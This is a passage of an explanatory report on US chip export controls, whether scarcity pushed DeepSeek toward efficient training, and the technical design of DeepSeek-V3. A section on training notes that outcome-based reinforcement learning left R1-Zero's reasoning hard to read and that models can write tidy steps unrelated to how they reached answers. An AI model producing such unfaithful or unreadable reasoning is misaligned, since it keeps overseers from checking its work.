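# Export controls, efficient training in Chinese AI labs, and the prospects for restraint in how AI is trained

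## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to buyers in China. These export controls are meant to slow Chinese progress in AI by limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can buy. In December 2024 and January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released language models that came close to the best American models of the time, and it reported that the training run behind them cost under 6 million dollars. Many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired, because engineers who could not buy more chips had learned to use the ones they had more efficiently. One of the January models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had learned to reason through mathematics problems without worked examples to copy. If a shortage of chips pushes labs toward such methods, and if those methods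 are less safe, it matters whether the United States or China would ever decline to use one.

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the company as the fund's subsidiary. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund and heads DeepSeek. The company publishes open-weight models, meaning it puts a finished model's internal numbers online for anyone to download, run and alter. DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the American chip designer Nvidia lost more than 600 billion dollars of market value in a single day.

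### The claim and its four links

John Villasenor argues in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that "scarcity fosters innovation." He reasons that a company with all the computing power it wants feels little pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by adding ever more of the best chips, so they focused on training models efficiently. Villasenor makes his argument conditional on DeepSeek's reported costs being accurate. He also expects that China will one day make leading chips of its own and will then have both plentiful computing power and efficient methods.

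The law professor Angela Zhang wrote in *DeepSeek Represents a Challenge to US Tech Oligopolies* (2025) that the restrictions had had "the opposite effect" from the one intended. In another passage, which CSIS quotes and disputes, she called China's efficiency "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Diplomat's *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), likewise said that the controls had forced Chinese companies to be more efficient. Others have since used the idea for different purposes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which argues for market incentives to save computing power, uses DeepSeek as its case study of what such an incentive can do.

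The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) makes a more guarded version of the claim. It argues that outside constraints, only some of them American, encouraged work in areas that richer companies had neglected, but that DeepSeek still needed very advanced chips and got them through gaps and delays in the controls.

Taken as far as the question of safety, the claim has four links:

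1. Export controls make computing power scarce for Chinese labs.
2. Scarcity leads those labs to more efficient methods, which reach the same capability with less compute, memory or money.
3. The efficient methods lean toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, and away from imitation, in which it learns by copying text.
4. Rivalry between the United States and China then stops either state from holding back from such a method because it judges the method less safe.

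People who accept one of these ideas often go on to accept the next, though the support for them is uneven. Villasenor's own article gives reason to doubt that the controls made chips scarce. It lists two older weaknesses of the controls, a robust black market in chips and the ease of renting computing power in another country. Both make computing power less scarce in China, so the more Chinese labs can get around the controls, the less the controls can explain their efficient training.

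The claim that chip scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient depends on what it would have done with as many chips as it wanted, which nobody observed. Its engineers might have found the same savings anyway, since efficiency saves money for a lab with any budget. CSIS makes this objection and points out that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency.

The commentators say much less about reinforcement learning. Villasenor does not mention it. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to linking it to the scarcity of chips. It describes the controls as a "selection pressure" and lists DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, among the innovations that replaced raw computing power, along with changes to the model's design and the precision of its arithmetic. But including GRPO in that list does not show that a lab short of chips would choose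 reinforcement learning over copying. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted toward saving compute after the 2022 controls, though this does not establish that the controls caused the shift. The areas they name are cheaper fine-tuning, faster running of finished models, compression, and AI on small devices, but not reinforcement learning.

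On rivalry, Villasenor advises the United States to "outrun the competition" through investment and light regulation. He does not say that restraint is impossible, but a government that follows such advice will be reluctant to give up a method that works. The argument from rivalry could hold even if the rest of the case failed, because two states racing each other might refuse to give up a powerful method whether or not a shortage of chips contributed to its invention.

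### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). At each position in a text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty, −log p. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The resulting base model continues text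 well but has not learned to answer anyone. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that it may follow a question with another question because questions often follow questions in its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same exercise on a much smaller body of text, typically dialogues in which a user asks for something and an assistant answers well. The penalty is usually the same, but the model now learns to produce answers like those in the dialogues.

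In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer instead of matching an example. The answer is scored, and the training program makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The score can come from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict which answers people like. Where answers are plainly right or wrong, it can also come from a program that compares a number with the known result or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the usual order.

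For the argument about scarcity, whether a training stage is imitation-based matters more than where it falls in the order of stages. Imitation-based training is any training that rewards a model for reproducing text that people or other models wrote. It includes pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which developers train one model (the "student") on the outputs of a more capable one (the "teacher"). American labs distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

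In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts whose final result passes a check more likely, regardless of the reasoning behind them. It is called pure reinforcement learning when developers apply it directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. "Pure" and "away from imitation" describe only the last stage of training, because the base model has already spent most of its training imitating text. According to DeepSeek's paper, its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and this exposure helped it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

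### Copying a solution and getting the answer right

Take a small problem. Pens come in packs of 3, and a pack costs 4 yuan. How much do 18 pens cost?

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given the problem with a worked solution: "18 pens make 6 packs. 6 × 4 = 24. The answer is 24." The training program goes through the solution token by token and raises the probability of each one. If the model would otherwise have added six 4s, it would also have reached 24, but with different tokens from those in the example. Training therefore still pushes it toward multiplication, so it learns the example's steps as well as its answer.

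In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the training program stores only the final answer to a problem, in this case 24. The model attempts the problem several times, and a checker compares the last number in each attempt with the stored answer.

| Reasoning in the attempt | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs; 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 24 | 1 |
| One pen costs about 1.33; 18 × 1.33 = 23.94 | 23.94 | 0 |
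| 18 ÷ 3 = 8; 8 × 3 = 24 | 24 | 1 |

The last attempt contains two mistakes that happen to cancel, so it gets the same reward as the first. The attempt with the rounded price followed a sensible method but gets no reward. Over thousands of problems, training still largely favors sound methods, because mistakes rarely cancel and sound methods are rewarded more often. But it doesn't correct style in the same way, because an attempt written in private shorthand, or in three languages at once, loses no reward as long as the final number is right.

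This difference matters for safety because a person can check a model's reasoning only as far as they can read it. Imitation ties the reasoning to text that people wrote, with steps a teacher could follow and correct. *DeepSeek-R1* credits supervised fine-tuning with making the learning process easier to interpret and reducing the risk of erratic behaviour. Outcome rewards don't constrain the reasoning, which DeepSeek wanted because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read as a result, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Imitation doesn't guarantee that people can check the reasoning either, because a model can write tidy steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer. When the copied text comes from another model, as in distillation, the student model takes on the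 teacher model's manner of reasoning, including any oddities the teacher model picked up from outcome rewards.

### Measuring compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They also measure it by chip time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) working for one hour.

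A rule of thumb gives the work for training on a body of text:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token in training. Predicting a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. The word "active" is needed because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for any given token.

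DeepSeek built R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every parameter were active for every token, the total would be about 18 times as large.

The same training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore averaged roughly 330 trillion operations per second. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's GPU-hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, which it rates as no better, and notes that some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Meta's total is about eleven times as large. Llama's 405 billion parameters are all active, about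 eleven times DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text, so the rule of thumb predicts a gap of about this size from the choice of design alone.

Slow links between chips raise the number of GPU-hours needed for training, because chips sit idle while they wait for data, but they don't change the number of operations. An engineer with restricted chips can therefore save GPU-hours by designing a model that needs fewer operations or by writing software that keeps the chips busy.

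Money is a looser measure than either. At a rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, 2.788 million hours cost 5.576 million dollars, the source of the famous figure of under 6 million. CSIS stresses that this covers the final run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. The figure is for DeepSeek-V3, although *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* and many others attribute it to R1, which required additional spending on reinforcement learning.

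The rule of thumb also assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter for every token, and it generates many attempts at each problem, some of them very long. A lab that gives up worked examples doesn't have to collect them, but it needs more compute, which the controls are supposed to have made scarce.

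## What the controls restricted and what Chinese labs could still obtain

In their first year, the controls mainly limited how quickly a Chinese lab's chips could pass data to one another, and did little to limit how much computing power the lab could buy. Later rules covered calculating speed, then memory, and most recently rented computing power, so "scarce compute" means different things in different years.

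The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules and decides on licence applications. Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if the bureau approves them, but for the most advanced chips bound for China it has usually applied a "presumption of denial", under which an application fails unless there is a strong reason to approve it.

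### From slow links to slow chips

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the rules the bureau released on 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. A chip needed a licence only if it could calculate at least roughly as fast as Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

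Nvidia's newer H100 exceeded both limits, with links of 900 GB/s. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculates about as fast as the H100 in the number formats that AI developers use, but its links run at only 400 GB/s. That was below the link limit, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

Slow links matter because large models are trained on many chips at once. A single H800 would have needed about 318 years to train DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek divided the work among 2,048 of them. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, and each transfer takes 2.25 times as long at 400 GB/s as at 900 GB/s. The cut applied to the links between chips inside a server. Servers communicate with each other over a separate, even slower network, which the cut did not affect. A lab loses less time to slow links if its software can keep the chips calculating while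 data is in transit, and DeepSeek's engineers devoted much of their effort to this problem.

The bureau measures calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Memory bandwidth, which became important in later rules, is the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory.

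| Chip | Calculating speed (TPP) | Links between chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test and began requiring a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its links. The H800's TPP was more than three times that threshold. A further test, TPP divided by the area of the chip, stopped manufacturers from selling the same performance as a bundle of smaller chips. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, gives 17 November as the effective date, although Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it in late October to stop shipping its most advanced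 chips. Chinese companies therefore had about a year to buy H800s lawfully, and they could keep the ones they had.

The 2023 rules also applied to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the firm itself is in Singapore or Dubai.

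Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits. It calculates at about 15 percent of the H800's speed, but its links run at the full 900 GB/s and its memory is faster than the H100's. This makes it poor for pre-training, which is mostly calculation, but much better for running a finished model, where the hardware often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than multiplying them. The H20 also suits the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates large numbers of attempts.

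The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which came out and took effect in December 2024, extended the controls to memory itself. It added a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. The requirement is again based on density, here the amount of data the memory can move per second for each square millimetre of its area. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the purpose as delaying Chinese AI and hampering China's own semiconductor industry. The rule did not stop sales of the H20, whose memory comes already packaged with the processor. It was aimed at companies such as Huawei, which designs its own AI processors but had depended on foreign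 memory for them.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing to investors. According to the filing, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its link speed, so it restricted the properties that the 2023 rules had left unrestricted. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

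The United States went further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. The rule does not limit link speed, though exporters have to report it. The bureau would therefore consider sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H800 it had stopped in 2023 and has links more than twice as fast.

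The new conditions restrict the number of chips more than their quality. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

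Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese labs, this time because of Beijing. The Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push companies toward domestic chips. Large numbers of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and the authorities could let some in if the shortage became severe. The scarcity of chips in China in 2026 is therefore partly the Chinese government's choice as well as a result of American rules.

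### Renting chips in other countries

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country and use it over the internet. The 2023 rules covered chips destined "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rules did not expressly say whether this included a chip in Malaysia whose owner rents it to a Chinese company. Chinese demand moved abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

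The bureau's guidance had encouraged the practice. The law firm WilmerHale quotes earlier advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2026 the bureau still told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

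That notice came in November, after revelations about the cloud firm Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries on a US restricted list that includes Russia and Iran. If a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such customers, its operator needs the licence. The notice exempts recommender systems of the kind online shops and social networks use.

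The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) defines a significant volume as a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would total about 32 million, well over twice the limit. With 750 H100s, a lab could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, but it would take about five months instead of two. It could also run small experiments, but training a model several times as large would be impractical.

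A lab can't get around the threshold by splitting a large job among several sites, because the bureau adds together data centres that share work over a network. The law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) that the rule also covers a third party that rents the chips and trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad notes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that the text doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's restricted customers together. If they share one allowance, each lab could be left with far fewer than 750 chips.

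The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they report what they are doing.

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and promised case-by-case review. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied. How much capacity Chinese labs lose will therefore depend partly on decisions the bureau makes in private.

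The Bureau of Industry and Security's legal position is less secure for remote access to chips than for shipments of them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions, and according to the *National Law Review*, the bureau now holds that those restrictions had covered rentals since 2023. Yet WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

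### The supply that remained

The best available estimates for these routes come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to the Hindustan Times, the institute estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth. The smuggling estimate is necessarily rough because customs records don't capture smuggling. But even if the true combined share were half as large, a substantial part of China's computing power would still come from chips that the controls were supposed to keep out of its reach.

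A *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times describes several large computing clusters inside China that contain smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Industry insiders told the *Journal* that these clusters fall far short of what Chinese labs need for training.

Stockpiles are a third source of Nvidia chips, and they mainly help the largest companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold many advanced chips, which will soften the effect of the November rule for a time. Smaller labs have smaller reserves, and developers' exposure to the rule varies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Bankers are already reconsidering a loan to Aolani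 Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article. Some Chinese companies are looking for computing capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China, though insiders doubt that they will find clusters large enough to train new models.

Huawei, the main domestic alternative, plans to produce about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far below demand according to the *Wall Street Journal* article. It tries to make up for weaker chips by using its experience in telecommunications networks to connect very large numbers of them. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but the research firm Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States.

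American rules are a large part of why Huawei can't make more processors. SMIC, which manufactures them, has trouble buying advanced chipmaking tools, which the controls have covered since 2022. Memory also limits production. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Huawei got some of its earlier supply because enforcement failed. CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei.

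Domestic supply is growing. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its 2023 share. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But if imports disappear, domestic chips could make up nearly the whole market while labs still have less computing power than they want.

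### How many chips DeepSeek had

No outsider has been able to count DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek's own papers describe a cluster of 2,048 H800s used to train V3 and an older cluster of about 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer built before the controls.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s and to be unable to talk about them because of the controls. He gave no evidence, and DeepSeek's American competitors were customers of his company. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, estimated a similar total that month from its own analysis of the supply chain, but for a mixture of related chips, with roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and H20s making up most of the rest. The H20 is much slower, so 50,000 chips in that mixture have only about half the calculating speed of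 50,000 H100s, a difference that people who repeat the number often leave out.

A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review showed DeepSeek using H800s it had acquired lawfully. Both had an interest in the answer, since the official was arguing for tighter controls and Nvidia was trying to keep its Chinese sales.

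DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips is consistent with the larger estimates, because a lab can train one model on 2,048 chips while using thousands of others for experiments and for serving customers. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, DeepSeek had far more chips than that training run suggests. It was still short of chips by American standards. Meta had announced that it would own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, seven times even Wang's figure.

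### Which resource was scarce, and when

From October 2022 to October 2023, a Chinese lab with enough money could lawfully buy chips that calculated about as fast as the best American ones, but it could not buy fast links between them. After the controls were extended to the H800, computing power became scarce too, because the best Nvidia chip still on lawful sale was the slower H20. Smuggling and rented capacity made the shortage less severe.

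DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 under both constraints. It trained them on H800s, which had slow links only because of the 2022 rules, and by 2024 the 2023 rules had left it no lawful way to buy more. It therefore had reason to reduce both communication and calculation, but the controls are more directly connected to its reductions in communication.

Huawei has been short of memory and manufacturing capacity, and the December 2024 rule made the memory shortage worse. Since November 2026, the most immediate threat to the labs has been losing access to large rented clusters, which they need most for pre-training. None of these later restrictions can explain DeepSeek-V3 or R1, because the memory rule took effect only weeks before DeepSeek released V3, and the restrictions on the H20 and remote access came after both models were public.

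## How DeepSeek fitted its models and software to restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combines techniques that reduce calculation, memory use or communication between chips. The H800 calculated at full speed but had slow links to other chips, so the techniques that reduce communication are the most likely responses to the chip. Most of what outsiders know about these techniques comes from DeepSeek's own engineers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices they made because of the H800 and gives measurements of the training run. The engineers have an interest in looking resourceful, but DeepSeek has published much of the software they describe, so others can test it.

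Much of the design comes from DeepSeek-V2, which the company released in mid-2024. According to *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview on the website of the software writer Martin Fowler, V2 was meant to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and the calculation it does on each token.

### Fewer calculations for each token

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part draws on information from earlier tokens. The other part, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores.

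V3 has 61 layers, 58 of which contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which the router chooses eight for each token. Epoch AI counts the parameters from the published configuration. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, so the routed experts hold 58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168, or about 654 billion, of V3's 671 billion parameters. A given token uses only one in 32 of the routed experts' parameters, or about 20 billion. Adding the 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts gives 37 billion active parameters.

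Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with V2 and with two dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The table combines their figures for training operations and for the memory each model needs per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training operations per token | Stored memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 155 billion | not given |
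| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

Zhao and colleagues say V3 needs an order of magnitude less computation. That is right compared with Llama, but V3 still needs nearly two-thirds as many operations per token as Alibaba's model.

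Google researchers were already training large mixtures of experts in 2020 and 2021, usually sending each token to one or two experts. DeepSeek's main change, which it published before V2, was to cut the experts into smaller pieces and use more of them at once. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If developers cut each expert into four and activate eight of the 64 pieces, the amount of calculation stays the same but the number of combinations rises to about 4.4 billion. The shared expert is meant to hold knowledge that every token needs, so the others don't each have to learn it.

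A router can also send too much work to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use during training, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) notes that this can make the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a correction to each expert's score. The training program lowers the correction when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert has too little work. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

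A mixture of experts saves calculation but uses more memory and communication. Even at one byte per parameter, V3 needs 671 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H800s. Because the experts are spread over many chips, tokens must travel between chips in almost every layer. A lab whose only problem was slow links would have had good reason to avoid this design. DeepSeek accepted the extra communication to reduce calculation, which appeals to any lab that has to pay for computing power.

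### Latent attention

When a model writes text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a "key", a list of numbers that the model matches against the new token's "query", and a "value", the information the model takes from that token if the match is strong. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it from memory each time the model writes another one.

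Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads. Wang and Kantarcioglu give the size of a standard cache, in numbers stored per token, as:

2 × heads × numbers per head × layers

V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each, so a standard cache would hold about 2 million numbers per token across all its layers, or 4 MB at two bytes per number. Multi-head latent attention instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one list of 512 numbers and stores only that. The matrices that would expand the list can be merged in advance with others in the layer, so the chip never has to rebuild the full keys and values.

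Models like V3 mark the order of words by rotating each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and this rotation prevents the merging. DeepSeek therefore put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The cache then holds (512 + 64) × 61 numbers per token, or about 35,000, which take up 70 KB.

V3's cache is one fifty-seventh the size of the standard one, but by 2024 few large models used the standard cache. Llama and Qwen use grouped-query attention, a 2023 technique from Google in which several heads share the same keys and values. V3's cache is about one-seventh the size of Llama's and one-fifth the size of Qwen's. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 7 GB and Llama 3.1 405B's takes up 52 GB.

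Latent attention first appeared in V2. DeepSeek reported that it used less memory than the standard version and gave better results. Wang and Kantarcioglu find the better results surprising, because compression can only lose information. They suspect that the separate position key explains the improvement, but DeepSeek has not published a test of that key on its own. Epoch AI is also unsure how far to trust DeepSeek's comparison.

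The smaller cache requires more arithmetic when the model generates text. Epoch AI estimates that attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. This trade is reasonable on an H800 but worse on the H20, which is strong in memory and weak in calculation. Latent attention does not help with slow links during training, and it would be just as useful to an American company serving millions of users.

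Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek adapted from work at Meta, also mainly helps V3 generate text faster. An extra layer learns to predict one token further ahead, and when V3 is in use, the main model checks that prediction. According to Zhao and colleagues, the main model accepts 80 to 90 percent of these predictions, which makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. The extra layer also adds to training time, but Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that DeepSeek did not report how much.

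### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most labs in 2024 trained their models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and half the time to send, and H800s and H100s multiply them about twice as fast. But 8-bit numbers are very coarse. Between 1 and 2, DeepSeek's format has only the values 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875.

To keep rounding errors small, developers multiply a group of numbers by a scaling factor that makes the largest just fit the format. If a whole matrix shares one factor, a single unusually large number can cause many of the small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 intermediate results and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so a large number can only affect the rounding of others in its group.

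Matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, but Zhao and colleagues found that the chip's fast multiplying units kept only 13 binary digits of the fraction in the running total. DeepSeek's software moved the total to the chip's ordinary units after every 128 products and continued the sum there in 32 bits. The most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, kept their original precision.

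DeepSeek tested the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. Accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and researchers at Microsoft and Intel had published methods for it, but Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model before V3 had been trained this way. The H100 has the same weakness in adding numbers as the H800, so an American lab training in 8 bits would have had to solve the same problem.

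### Working around slow links

Each H800 server holds eight chips connected by Nvidia's NVLink. The usual NVLink figure of 400 GB/s counts traffic in both directions, so a chip can send at 200 GB/s, or about 160 in practice. It sends data to chips in other servers over a network called InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice. An H100 can send at 450 GB/s over NVLink, but its InfiniBand connection is no faster than the H800's.

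DeepSeek's most direct response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. In this technique, several chips share each large matrix multiplication and have to combine their results before the next step can start, which happens several times in every layer. Labs with H100s often use it inside a server, where links are fast. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient for training. DeepSeek still sometimes uses it when running the finished model, to produce answers sooner.

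DeepSeek divided the model in other ways. It gave different layers to different groups of chips, which is called pipeline parallelism, and within each group it spread the experts of a layer over 64 chips in eight servers. The second arrangement produces a great deal of traffic. Epoch AI worked out how long it would take if every token went to its eight experts over InfiniBand:

- each token is a list of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, sent to 8 experts in each of 58 layers
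- for 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes about 10²⁰ bytes
- 2,048 chips receiving 50 GB/s each would need about 11 days

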